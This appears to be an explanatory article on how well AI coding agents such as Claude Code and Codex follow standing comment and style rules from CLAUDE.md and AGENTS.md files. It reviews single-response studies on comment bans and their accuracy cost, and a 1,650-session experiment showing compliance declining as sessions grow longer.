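# Do AI coding agents keep to written style rules? Comment rules and other standing instructions over long editing sessions

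## What standing style rules are and how a coding agent receives them

A standing style rule is a written instruction about the form of code, which a developer gives an AI coding agent once and expects it to follow in all later work. Many such rules concern comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. Suppose a project's instruction file contains the line "no comments except where the reason is not obvious". The agent's first few edits follow the rule. By the tenth, although the rule still applies and is still in the model's input, nearly every new line has a comment above it that only restates the code, such as "increment the counter" above a line that adds one to a counter.

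### From a file on disk to the model's input

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands by itself to complete a programming task. The model can only take in and produce text, so software called a harness supplies its prompts, tools and files and carries out its commands. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex CLI, from OpenAI, are two widely used harnesses.

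*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness and the model work together in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user. A turn is one user message and all the work that follows from it, which can include hundreds of tool calls. A session is a continuous series of turns with a shared history. The context window is the most text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), that the model can take into account at one time, including its own output.

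A coding agent usually receives standing rules through a context file, a text file in the project whose instructions the harness gives to the agent in each session. Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md. The rival name, AGENTS.md, began with Codex, and *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) lists Cursor, Amp and GitHub Copilot's coding agent among the tools that adopted it. *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the number of public AGENTS.md files on GitHub grew from about 20,000 in August 2025 to 1.4 million in November 2026.

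According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's harness looks for separate CLAUDE.md files for the whole organisation, the individual developer and the project. It joins them end to end, placing the project's file after the personal one without replacing it. It leaves out files in subfolders until the agent reads something in that subfolder. The harness sends the joined text to the model as a user message, directly after the system prompt, which holds the harness maker's own instructions. According to Anthropic's *Give Claude context*, the harness does not reread the files on each turn, so a developer who corrects a rule mid-session may see no effect until the next session.

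Codex builds its input in a similar way. By the tenth edit of a session it looks roughly like this, from top to bottom:

1. a system message, which OpenAI's server controls
2. the definitions of the available tools
3. the harness's base instructions for the particular model
4. developer messages about file permissions and any custom settings
5. a user message with the standing instructions, AGENTS.md among them, the more specific ones later
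6. a note on the current folder and command shell
7. the user's request
8. every tool call, tool output and message since then, including the nine earlier edits

Only the last item grows. Bolin explains that each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one so that the server can reuse earlier computation. The rule therefore stays near the top, word for word, while other text is added below it. Much of that text is code, including any comments, and the model wrote some of it.

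The exception is when a session comes close to filling the context window. The harness then compacts the session, replacing the history with a much shorter version. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder from disk and puts it back into the context. A rule that the developer only typed into the conversation isn't reloaded and can be lost, and a rule in a subfolder's file returns only when the agent next reads a file in that subfolder. Codex can also lose part of a long set of rules at the start of a session, because, as Griffiths notes, it cuts off the combined context files at 32 KiB unless the user raises the cap. So agents sometimes break a rule because the model no longer has it or never received it. This doesn't explain the case above, where the rule was in the main file throughout.

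### Which instruction ranks higher

A coding agent takes instructions from at least six places. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) lists the harness's defaults, the system prompt, tool descriptions, descriptions of skills (reusable guides for a particular kind of task), project files such as CLAUDE.md, and the user's request. More than one of these may cover comments. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that transcripts of the company's own Claude Code sessions contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments" within a single request. Claude Code's system prompt used to include "default to writing no comments". For the Claude 5 models, Anthropic replaced this with an instruction to match the comment density of the surrounding code. The same comment rule in a project file can therefore agree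 with the harness in one version and conflict with it in the next.

AI companies train their models on an instruction hierarchy to settle such clashes. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a rule that a model should follow a lower-priority instruction only when it does not conflict with a higher-priority one. Developers teach this by fine-tuning, which is further training, on made-up examples of conflicting instructions. An instruction's rank usually depends on the label of the message it comes in. In the common scheme that *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes, system messages rank above user messages, and user messages above tool output.

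OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions on a finer scale, from root rules, which nobody can override, through system, developer and user instructions down to guidelines, which even hints from the context can override. Tool output and the model's own earlier messages have no authority. A context file may reach the model as the output of a file-reading tool, so the spec makes an exception for coding, where a user who asks for a new feature implicitly gives authority to the project's AGENTS files and to relevant code comments. If two instructions of equal rank conflict, the later one takes precedence.

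In Codex, the AGENTS.md rule arrives in a user message, so it has the same rank as the user's request. If the user's request for the tenth edit were "document every function", it should take precedence over the rule, and Griffiths gives the same convention for AGENTS.md files. But "fix the date parser" doesn't contradict anything in the file, so the rule still applies. The comments in the nine earlier edits have no authority to override it, so by OpenAI's own standards a tenth edit full of needless comments is clearly a failure.

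Models do not learn the ranking perfectly in training. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that a model can give too much weight to a user request even when a higher-priority system instruction should prevail. Huang and colleagues tested the order of precedence in a small pilot with four conflicts and nine model builds, by moving instructions between places in the prompt. System prompts, project files and user requests prevailed over tool and skill descriptions, and depth in the prompt did not explain the order. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who keeps rules in CLAUDE.md, but the pilot only tested conflicts between instructions. In the tenth edit of a session, a comment rule conflicts only with the model's habit of commenting, which the hierarchy does not rank because a habit has no message label.

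The harness also doesn't check the result against the rules. Anthropic's documentation describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". Enforcing the rules requires a separate program, such as a hook (a script the harness runs at a fixed point) or a linter (which checks code against fixed style rules).

### Four kinds of comment rule

"Rules about comments" covers at least four different demands, and an agent can meet one while failing another. This Python function works out how many seconds a program should wait before it repeats a failed request:

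```python
def retry_delay(attempt):
    delay = 2 ** attempt
    if delay > 30:
        delay = 30
    return delay
```

Under a rule that forbids comments, these five lines are correct as they stand, and adding even a useful comment would break the rule. nilenso's *How System Prompts Reveal Model Biases* (2026) collects comment rules from the system prompts of several harnesses. It quotes such a rule from an older Codex prompt, which forbade inline comments unless the user explicitly requested them.

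A rule that limits comments leaves room for judgement. Suppose the 30 has a reason that no reader could find in the code:

```python
def retry_delay(attempt):
    delay = 2 ** attempt
    # The server closes idle connections after 30 seconds.
    if delay > 30:
        delay = 30
    return delay
```

This comment is fine, but "Cap the delay at 30" in the same place would not be, because the code already shows that. The Gemini CLI prompt that nilenso quotes includes a rule for this, which is to write few comments and to focus them more on why the code does something than on what it does.

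Other rules require a certain comment, for example a docstring, the short description that Python programmers put at the top of a function:

```python
def retry_delay(attempt):
    """Return the seconds to wait before the next attempt."""
    delay = 2 ** attempt
    if delay > 30:
        delay = 30
    return delay
```

A sample rule in Anthropic's documentation, "Include OpenAPI documentation comments", applies to files that define a web API. An agent breaks this rule by leaving comments out, so a model that already tends to write them may comply even without the rule.

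Last, a rule can tell the agent to preserve the comments that are already there. Say the function contains the note about idle connections, and the task is to make the delay grow faster. Exactly one line should change:

```diff
 def retry_delay(attempt):
-    delay = 2 ** attempt
+    delay = 3 ** attempt
     # The server closes idle connections after 30 seconds.
     if delay > 30:
         delay = 30
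     return delay
```

An agent that rewrites a whole function to change one digit also has to reproduce any comments in it, and can drop or reword them. The finished file may look tidy, so the change is visible only in a comparison with the old version. A rule to preserve existing comments can also conflict with a ban on comments, since an agent told only "no comments" might reasonably delete the old ones too. The older Codex prompt guarded against this by limiting the clean-up to inline comments that the agent itself had added.

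### Measuring whether an agent followed a rule

The usual measure is the compliance rate, the share of times an agent followed a rule when it applied. If the agent followed a rule 40 times and broke it 10 times, the rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Cases where the rule didn't apply aren't counted, such as an edit that touches no functions when the rule is about docstrings.

It is easy to check whether an agent kept a ban on comments, because a program can parse the code and find every comment. A program can also compute the comment share (the percentage of the model's code output, in tokens, that lies inside comments), confirm that a docstring exists, though not that it is true, and compare old and new files for missing comments. A limit is harder to check. The good comment on `retry_delay` and the useless one both take up a handful of tokens, so telling them apart requires a reader, either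 a person or a second language model acting as judge. Most rules in realistic collections seem to need such a reader. In Harness-IF, fixed checks covered 13.3% of the verdicts, and a GPT-5.2 judge had a part in nearly all the rest. Judge models make mistakes, so a difference of a point or two on such a benchmark is weak evidence that one agent follows rules better than another.

Even a flawless check can't show whether an agent complied because of a rule or would have done the same without it. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) measured comment shares in single answers, with and without an instruction to write no comments. Without the instruction, the share was 39.5% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 1.4% for Grok-4.1-Fast. With it, the shares were 0.1% and 0.3%. Because the Grok model wrote few comments even without the instruction, its low share with it is weak evidence that it follows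 instructions about comments.

A model's default behaviour is what it does without a rule, and an against-default rule is one that requires something else. A compliance rate means little unless the reader knows which kind of rule it describes. If an agent leaves 90% of functions uncommented by default, 92% compliance with a ban on comments is a gain of two percentage points. Researchers can measure the default by running the same task without the rule, as Huang and colleagues did for some of the rules in their benchmark.

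The standard score for coding agents, the share of tasks whose tests pass, does not measure whether an agent follows comment rules, because comments do not affect how code runs. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agent set-ups, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on real programming tasks. Adding context files did not significantly change the share of tasks solved, but it raised costs by over 20% on average. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found little change in pass rates across 288 runs. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of its runs without the project's AGENTS.md and 55.6% with it, while Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. Khatri had only 15 to 17 tasks per agent, too few to rule out a modest effect.

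Although the share of solved tasks hardly moved in either study, the instructions appear to have changed how the agents worked. The agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a context file mentioned it, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file did. In one of Khatri's three projects, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than twenty minutes, and Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, though that comparison is based on only a handful of tasks.

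## Single-response experiments: telling a model not to comment

The simplest test of a comment rule uses one question and one answer. Researchers give a model a programming problem and an instruction about comments, then count the comments in the code it returns. The model has no tools and no earlier edits or conversation in its input, so if it breaks the rule, the length of the session can't be the reason.

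### How much models comment by default

*Talking to Itself While Coding* compares 88 models on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming contest problems. The researchers ran 14 of the models themselves and took the answers of the other 74 from the benchmark's public leaderboard. They computed each model's comment share, counting docstrings as comments.

Comment shares vary widely, even between models that solve the problems about equally well. Sixteen models had a pass@1 of at least 80%, meaning their first answer passed the tests on at least 80% of the problems. Among them, Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B (pass@1 of 81.0%) had a comment share of 0.1%, while the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (pass@1 of 81.5%) had a share of 71.4%. Across all 88 models, about one in ten had a share below 2% and nearly half had a share above 20%.

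Models from the same company can differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini had a share of 0.6%, while its GPT-5.4-Nano had 39.4%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 7.7% in its June 2024 release to 20.3% in its October 2024 release. A developer who switches to a newer version may therefore need a comment rule that made no difference before. Settings seem to matter too. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from Alibaba, had a share of 13.5% in the leaderboard's answers and 37.7% when the researchers ran it.

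Most of these comments describe what the code does, which is the kind of comment developers complain about. For 13 of the models, the researchers had a language model label each comment line as giving a reason for the code or describing what it does. On a sample of 100 snippets, its labels for reasons agreed fairly well with a human's. The share of comment lines that gave a reason ranged from 3.5% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite to 40.7% for GPT-5.4-Nano. Some descriptive comments are useful, such as one that names the algorithm. Still, a rule such as "comment only where the reason is not obvious" conflicts with most of the comments these models write by default.

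Heavy commenting predates current models. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) observed 243 programmers, mostly students, working on short tasks with or without help from models such as GPT-3.5 and Code Llama. Participants with AI autocomplete added an average of 0.85 comments to the code they were given, compared with 0.41 for those without AI. The models may not have written all the extra comments, because programmers often type a comment to prompt the autocomplete. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2024) found that wrong answers from seven models of that period tended to contain more comments than right ones. It suggested that models might explain more when they are uncertain, or might be copying a pattern in their training data. The 88-model comparison gives little reason to treat comments as a sign of wrong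 code, because within a typical model the correlation between comment share and passing the tests was close to zero (a median of −0.05). A minority of models showed a stronger link.

### Bans and limits

For the main test of instructions, the researchers gave 14 models the full set of problems under ten different conditions, with one answer per problem. In one condition the prompt had no comment policy. In each of the others, they added a short policy to the system prompt. Three of these policies set the amount of commenting:

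- "None" told the model to output only the final code with all comments removed. It ruled out inline comments, block comments, docstrings and "any explanatory text".
- "Rare" allowed comments if they were "SHORT and rare", with at most one per logical block. It ruled out docstrings and multi-line explanations, and told the model not to repeat an idea.
- "Dense" asked for two to five lines of comment before each major block, explaining the reasoning, the edge cases and why the approach is correct.

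The other six policies prescribed what the comments should explain or where they should go.

These conditions favour compliance because the instruction is short and explicit, it comes just before the problem, and there is no existing code whose style could conflict with it. However, most of the 14 models are small or cheap, and none is a leading lab's best model. The table gives the comment share for seven of them, in percent.

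| Model | No policy | Ban ("none") | Limit ("rare") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B-IT | 58.6 | 7.3 | 42.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 39.5 | 0.1 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 39.4 | 9.4 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 37.7 | 26.6 | 27.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.6 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Mistral-Small-2603 | 16.9 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 11.8 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Average of all 14 models | 22.7 | 6.3 | 14.9 |

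The ban brought the share below 10% in 12 of the 14 models. The exceptions were Qwen3-235B-A22B and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which went from 36.3% to 24.6%. A strong commenting habit doesn't by itself explain the failures. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B-A22B started within two points of each other, but the same instruction cut Gemini's share to almost nothing and Qwen's by less than a third.

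A 10% threshold is also generous for a ban, since full compliance means zero. GPT-5.4-Nano's 9.4% could come from a few stray comments in every answer, or from a model that comments as usual in about a quarter of its answers and not at all in the rest. An average share can't distinguish between these two patterns, which would be very different for a developer.

One short comment per block, which the limit allows, can fill a fair part of a short program, so Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite may have followed the policy exactly and still ended up with a comment share of 18.8%. Gemma-4-E4B-IT, a small open model from Google, almost certainly broke the policy. Its answers under the limit averaged 668 tokens of code, and 42% of that, about 280 tokens, was comments. If a short comment takes ten tokens, that makes 28 comments in one contest solution. The comment share rose slightly under the limit for CodeGeeX4-9B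 and Llama-4-Maverick.

All 14 models had a lower comment share under the ban than under the limit, so a ban is the more effective way to get fewer comments. This doesn't show that models obey a ban better, because a ban also calls for fewer comments, and comment shares alone don't give a compliance rate for "rare". Models do seem to interpret "rare" differently. Under the limit, Mistral-Small-2603 cut its comment share by 85% and GPT-5.4-Nano by only 24%. A developer who wants a few good comments therefore depends on how many the model takes that to mean.

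Asking for more comments worked on every model. Under "dense", the average share rose to 55.4%, and even GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, which hardly comments by default, went from 0.6% to 55.8%. Another policy came from Google's Python style guide, which many human teams use. It calls for comments only on the tricky parts of the code, but also for a docstring in every function. The average share under this policy was 45.5%, twice the default, so pasting a standard style guide into a context file to reduce comments may increase them.

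Bohr (2025), in *Show and Tell*, tested a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a rule that requires judgement. The model had to write a program that summarises data files. In one condition, the system prompt asked for the minimum code that works and for no docstrings unless a function's purpose was "non-obvious from the name and signature". Over 40 runs with this prompt, 37.9% of functions and classes had a docstring, compared with 99.6% over 40 runs with an empty system prompt. In a third condition, two short example functions in a concise style replaced the written rules, and 99.5% had a docstring. Written rules can therefore reduce docstrings that a model would otherwise add almost everywhere, at least in a first answer. Bohr counted docstrings without judging which functions needed one, so the 37.9% mixes permitted docstrings with violations. The request for minimum code may also have contributed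 to the drop.

### The cost in accuracy

In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, telling models not to write comments significantly lowered pass@1 for four of them. It fell by 14.5 percentage points for Gemma-4-E4B-IT, 13.6 for GPT-5.4-Nano, 6.9 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 6.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. No other model had a statistically significant loss. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 3.4 points higher, though the paper's tables are inconsistent on whether that gain is significant.

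The models that lost accuracy were those that commented heavily by default and cut back sharply under the ban. Six of the 14 models had a default comment share above 20%. Four of these cut it to below 10% and lost accuracy. The other two, Qwen3-235B-A22B and MiMo-V2-Flash, largely ignored the ban, keeping a share of about a quarter, and lost no accuracy. The remaining eight models had a default share below 17%, so they had few comments to remove, and none lost a significant amount of accuracy. Fourteen models is a small sample, but the split is hard to attribute to chance.

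The missing comments may not have caused the whole loss. The ban also covered "any explanatory text", so a model that would normally have written out its approach before the code couldn't do that either. The limit helps to separate the two effects because it restricted only comments. Under the limit, Gemma-4-E4B-IT still lost 7.6 points, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 5.5 points each. GPT-5.4-Nano, which kept commenting heavily despite the limit, lost only 2.6 points, which is within the range of chance. These results are consistent with comments accounting for a good part of the effect.

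Any extra instruction about the form of code can lower accuracy somewhat. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added rules on things like line length, docstring format and the number of branches in a function to the same set of contest problems. With one added rule, Claude 4 Opus lost 4.6% of its original score and OpenAI's o4 mini lost 5.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nothing. With five rules, o4 mini lost 12.3%. These are shares of the original score, so the drops in percentage points are smaller. This general effect may account for part of the loss in models that comment heavily, but it doesn't explain why the comment ban didn't hurt models that comment lightly.

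Bohr saw no such drop in correctness with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nearly all the programs worked with or without the rules. But the task was easy, and a program passed if it produced any summary at all. Contest problems are much harder, and a model that solves about half of them has a lot of room to get worse.

*Talking to Itself While Coding* therefore suggests running a model on the same problems with and without a ban on comments, then choosing the comment policy based on the difference. This takes little effort, but it would have to be repeated for each new model.

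### Comments as working notes

Leaving out comments can make a program worse, even though they are meant for human readers. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, so a comment above a block of code is part of the input from which the model produces that block. If the comment contains the idea for the solution, the model can use it.

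The researchers tested this by putting comments into a model's answer. Three stronger models, one of them Claude Opus 4.7, solved each problem and wrote 5 to 15 lines of comment above their code. The researchers removed the code, placed the comments at the start of the answer for each of four small, weaker models as though that model had written them, and let it continue.

When the stronger model's own solution was correct, its comments raised the weaker model's pass@1 by 17.2 points on average. In one problem, the program has to count the words a person could have meant to type, given that they may have held down one key for too long. For "hellooo" the answer is four: the word as typed, "helooo", "helloo" and "hello". Without help, Qwen3-8B multiplied the lengths of the runs of identical letters, which gives six. When it was given comments from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite with the instruction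 to add up the extra letters, it wrote a correct program.

Several controls suggest that the content of the comments produced the gain. Comments from failed solutions made no reliable difference, but this is weak evidence because the small models solved few of those hard problems anyway. A better control used correct comments with one central step changed to be wrong, keeping the same length and confident tone. On the same problems, Qwen3-8B scored 53.6% without comments from another model, 70.8% with the correct ones and 48.2% with the altered ones. Comments written for a different problem lowered scores by 20.8 points on average, and random text of the same length lowered them by 17.9. Shuffling the lines of a correct comment preserved about two thirds of the gain, so the lines seem to work mostly as separate hints and much less as a step-by-step argument.

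The researchers repeated the test with classes that had to fit into real Java and C# projects, which is closer to ordinary programming. On the Java tasks, correct comments turned 41 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures across the four models. Comments for the wrong task turned 18 failures into passes and 65 passes into failures. The C# tasks were so hard for these models that correct comments had no clear effect, but wrong ones still hurt results.

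These results don't mean that a model can improve its code by commenting more, since a model that doesn't know the right approach can't write it into a comment. When the researchers asked the four small models to write such comments themselves, only Qwen3-8B improved significantly, by 4.4 points under "dense". That is about a quarter of the 18.1 points it gained on average from other models' correct comments. Asking two larger models for an explicit plan before the code made no significant difference.

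The prefilled comments came from other models, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about why the ban hurt the heavy commenters. The researchers think these models depend on the comments they normally write first. GPT-5.4-Nano fits this explanation well, since it lost 13.6 points when it had to stop commenting and gained 5.8 when it had to comment more. Gemma-4-E4B-IT fits less well, since it lost 14.5 points under the ban but also 11.5 under "dense". It seems to do worse when pushed away from its usual style in either direction.

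If models do use comments as working notes, the wording of a ban matters. The policy in this experiment left the model nowhere in its visible answer to work things out. A coding agent usually has other places to do that, such as the messages it writes between edits, and a rule like "no comments in the code" doesn't restrict them. Such a rule would probably reduce accuracy less than the policy did on these contest problems, though a single-response test can't measure this. Developers sometimes forbid explanations as well, to save tokens, which would bring the agent closer to the conditions in which GPT-5.4-Nano lost almost a quarter of its correct answers.

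## A controlled experiment: one comment rule across 1,650 coding sessions

In the single-response experiments, a model had to apply a comment rule to one short program. A coding agent has to apply a standing rule to every function it writes, while the session fills with files, tool output and its own earlier code. A controlled experiment from May 2026 measured how well Claude Code does this with one simple comment rule. It covered 1,650 sessions and varied how the project's context files presented the rule.

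### The rule and the sessions

The rule required the agent to begin every function it created or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. The comment doesn't affect the program, and following the rule takes no judgement, so an agent that has read the rule can hardly misunderstand it.

Each session started from a clean copy of the project. Claude Code received a single prompt with one of five tasks and worked until it finished. The two projects, both TypeScript web applications, were a starter template for websites and Umami, a web analytics application with 663 files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 1,200 sessions on the template and 150 on Umami. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each had 150 sessions on the template. Every arrangement of context files got 50 sessions, because the same agent writes different code each time it is given the same task.

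Two of the tasks were to add a button and to add an endpoint that reports whether the server is running. Each usually needed only one function. The other three tasks were to add a login system, reorganise an existing sidebar and build an analytics dashboard, and these took 15 to 18 functions on average. Across all the sessions, the agents wrote or changed 16,050 functions. A script parsed the code and checked each function for the marker, so the results don't depend on a judge model.

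In the 200 sessions without the rule, the agents wrote 1,669 functions, and none had the marker. No model adds it by habit, so every marker in the other sessions is a response to the rule.

When Sonnet 4.6 had the rule on the template, it marked about 63% of its functions, which is low for a rule this easy. Most sessions contain some marked functions, so the low rate isn't due to the model never receiving the rule. In about one session in ten, the agent explicitly acknowledged the rule. It marked 72.0% of the functions in those sessions, compared with 62.8% in the others, so an agent may still break a rule more than a quarter of the time after acknowledging it.

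Once the researcher accounted for differences between tasks, the number of markers in a session was not detectably related to how many tests the code passed. The estimate is imprecise, but there is also little reason to expect a fixed eleven-character comment to make a model less accurate, because adding it doesn't take away a place to work through the problem, as a ban on comments can.

### File length, position and contradicting files

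When an agent ignores a rule, developers often blame the length of the context file, the rule's position in the middle of it, or a contradiction in another file. The experiment varied these factors one or two at a time, using Sonnet 4.6 on the template.

| What varied | Versions tested | Compliance rate, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
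| Line on which the rule stood, in a 250-line file | 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; plus AGENTS.md; plus two more CLAUDE.md files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in a second file | absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Combinations, such as a long file with the rule at the bottom, made no detectable difference either.

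A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to find one. To tell which, the researcher computed Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data favoured "no effect" by about ten to one for file length and about nineteen to one for the contradicting rule. These ratios depend partly on how large an effect one expects beforehand, but they stayed above four to one under every assumption the researcher tried. The researcher tested file length for a steady rise or fall, so the result is weaker evidence against a pattern in which medium-sized files do best.

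There is no such support for an effect of rule position or the number of files. The largest gap was 5.9 points for position, between the top and bottom of the file, and 6.5 points for the number of files, between two and four. Both gaps had a margin of error of about six points either way. The study's conclusion that this rules out effects of more than six points is too optimistic, because an estimate of six with a margin of six is compatible with anything from zero to about twelve. The data don't rule out a small gain from putting the most important rule at the top of a single file.

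The shortest file in the experiment had the lowest compliance. This conflicts with Anthropic's documentation, which recommends fewer than 200 lines per CLAUDE.md and warns that longer files "reduce adherence". The tested lengths were realistic. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) examined 22,854 popular GitHub projects and found that a typical set of agent instructions has 818 words, with the middle 80% between 163 and 3,010. The experiment's 250-line file had two or three thousand tokens, perhaps 1,500 to 2,300 words. At the same density, the 25-line and 500-line files would lie near the two ends of Zarzycki's range.

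The number of rules may matter more than the number of lines. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, such as a required first word or a list of forbidden words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of its essays with 10 rules, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. Some of this drop comes from having more rules to break. If the rules succeed or fail independently, a model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time will follow all 80 in fewer than 2% of essays. But Sonnet 5 also seems to have followed each rule less reliably as rules were added. On the same assumption, its scores imply that it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time when there were 10 and 96.5% when there were 40. The essay rules all applied to one short text, while many lines in a context file don't apply to the function being written. A long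 file may therefore have little effect on whether an agent follows one prominent rule, yet contain more rules than the agent can follow at once. The marker experiment scored only one rule, so it can't show this.

**Position.** Other studies have found that position within a single prompt matters. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that most models followed rules at the start of a list more reliably than those at the end, while Claude and Gemini models did better on later ones. In the marker experiment, Sonnet 4.6 instead had its best result at the top, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. Earlier research on long prompts also found that models make less use of material in the middle, but mostly in texts much longer than a 250-line file. Putting rules in the user's message instead of the system prompt can also affect compliance, but not in a consistent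 direction. When Eliav moved 160 rules this way, compliance rose by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, fell by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and didn't detectably change for Sonnet 5.

The contradicting rule banned comments inside functions, so an agent that obeyed it could not write the marker there. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions. Compliance with the marker rule rose by 0.3 points, whereas it should have dropped by about 20 if Sonnet 4.6 had followed the ban even a third of the time.

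The most likely explanation is that the model often didn't have the ban in its input. The ban was in AGENTS.md, and the Sonnet sessions ran on version 2.1.92 of Claude Code. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md directly only since version 2.1.277, and by default it still does so only when the project has no CLAUDE.md. In the older version, the model would have seen the ban only if CLAUDE.md imported AGENTS.md or the agent happened to open it. The nineteen-to-one result is therefore good evidence that an AGENTS.md beside a CLAUDE.md does little harm in Claude Code, but poor evidence about what a model does when both rules are in its input. The same problem affects the comparison between one file and two.

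Few projects are in the situation the experiment tested. Zarzycki found 2,388 projects with both files, and in only 598 of them did each file have content of its own. In most of the others, one file points to the other. Contradictions also occur within a single file, a case the marker experiment didn't test, and the model then receives both instructions. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes a file with one instruction to put components in `packages/ui/components` and another, a few lines later, to create them in `packages/components`. An automatic search flagged 28 such conflicts, and a researcher who read them confirmed 16.

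### Compliance falls as the agent writes more functions

The largest effect the study reports came from the number of functions the agent had already written in the session, which the researcher hadn't set out to vary. Later functions were less likely to have the marker.

The study expresses this decline in odds. The odds of compliance are the number of functions that follow the rule for each one that breaks it. If an agent marks 70% of its functions, it marks seven for every three it leaves unmarked, so the odds are 7/3, or 2.33. For each further function in a session, the odds were 5.6% lower on average, which means that they were multiplied by 0.944 (95% confidence interval 0.937 to 0.951). Statisticians call this multiplier an odds ratio. After *k* further functions:

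odds = starting odds × 0.944^*k*

Suppose an agent starts out following the rule 70% of the time. After ten more functions, its odds of compliance are 2.33 × 0.56 = 1.31, or a rate of 57%. After twenty, they are 2.33 × 0.32 = 0.74, or 42%. The drop from one function to the next is too small to notice, but by the end of a medium-sized task the agent breaks the rule more often than it follows it.

The statistical model gave each session and each task its own starting level. Without this, difficult tasks might produce both more functions and worse compliance, which could look like a decline even if compliance held steady within every session. Ordering the functions by their position in the finished files, instead of by when the agent wrote them, gave a steeper decline, with an odds ratio of 0.909.

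The decline also appeared outside the main set of sessions. The researcher compared three groups of sessions that used the same Claude Code version and file arrangement. The odds ratio per function was 0.960 for Sonnet 4.6 on the template, 0.971 for Opus 4.6 on the template and 0.934 for Sonnet 4.6 on Umami. Starting from 70%, Opus 4.6 would be at about 64% after ten further functions, and Sonnet 4.6 on Umami at about 54%. The three confidence intervals overlap, so the groups may share one rate of decline. Each interval lies below 1, though only barely for the two groups on the template.

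The agent usually broke the rule for the first time early in the session. Of the 1,150 sessions in which Sonnet 4.6 had the rule on the template, 756 had at least one function without the marker, and in half of these the first omission came by the fourth function. The other 394 had no omissions, but most of them were sessions on the two small tasks. Those tasks account for 460 sessions, and so few of their functions lacked the marker that at most 82 of the sessions can have had an omission. The agent therefore broke the rule at least once in at least 674 of the 690 longer sessions, or about 98%.

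After the first omission, the agent still marked 55.0% of its functions. The rule was still in its input, and the agent followed it intermittently, missing it on one function and returning to it later. A developer therefore can't conclude from one unmarked function that the agent has stopped following the rule, or from several marked ones that it will mark the rest.

The early omissions also suggest that a slow decline may not describe every session. Some sessions may have followed the rule poorly from the start, while others started well and got worse. The 0.944 average combines both kinds. Clearer wording might help with the first problem, but the second needs an intervention later in the session, such as a hook that repeats the rule.

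### Where the decline happens

Individual tasks differ from the average. The next table covers the Sonnet 4.6 sessions on the template. It gives no odds ratio for the two small tasks because their sessions were too short for a decline to show.

| Task | Functions per session | Compliance rate | Odds ratio per further function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server status endpoint | 1.0 | 82.6% | – |
| Button | 1.2 | 84.4% | – |
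| Login system | 16.0 | 72.7% | 1.005 |
| Sidebar refactoring | 17.5 | 45.1% | 0.955 |
| Analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% | 0.831 |

On the dashboard, compliance fell much faster than average. With an odds ratio of 0.831, an agent that starts at 70% compliance would fall to 27% after ten further functions. On the login system, compliance dipped early but later recovered, so there was no overall decline. The worked example above therefore describes an average session that may not resemble any real one. With only three tasks of any length, it is impossible to tell which pattern is typical.

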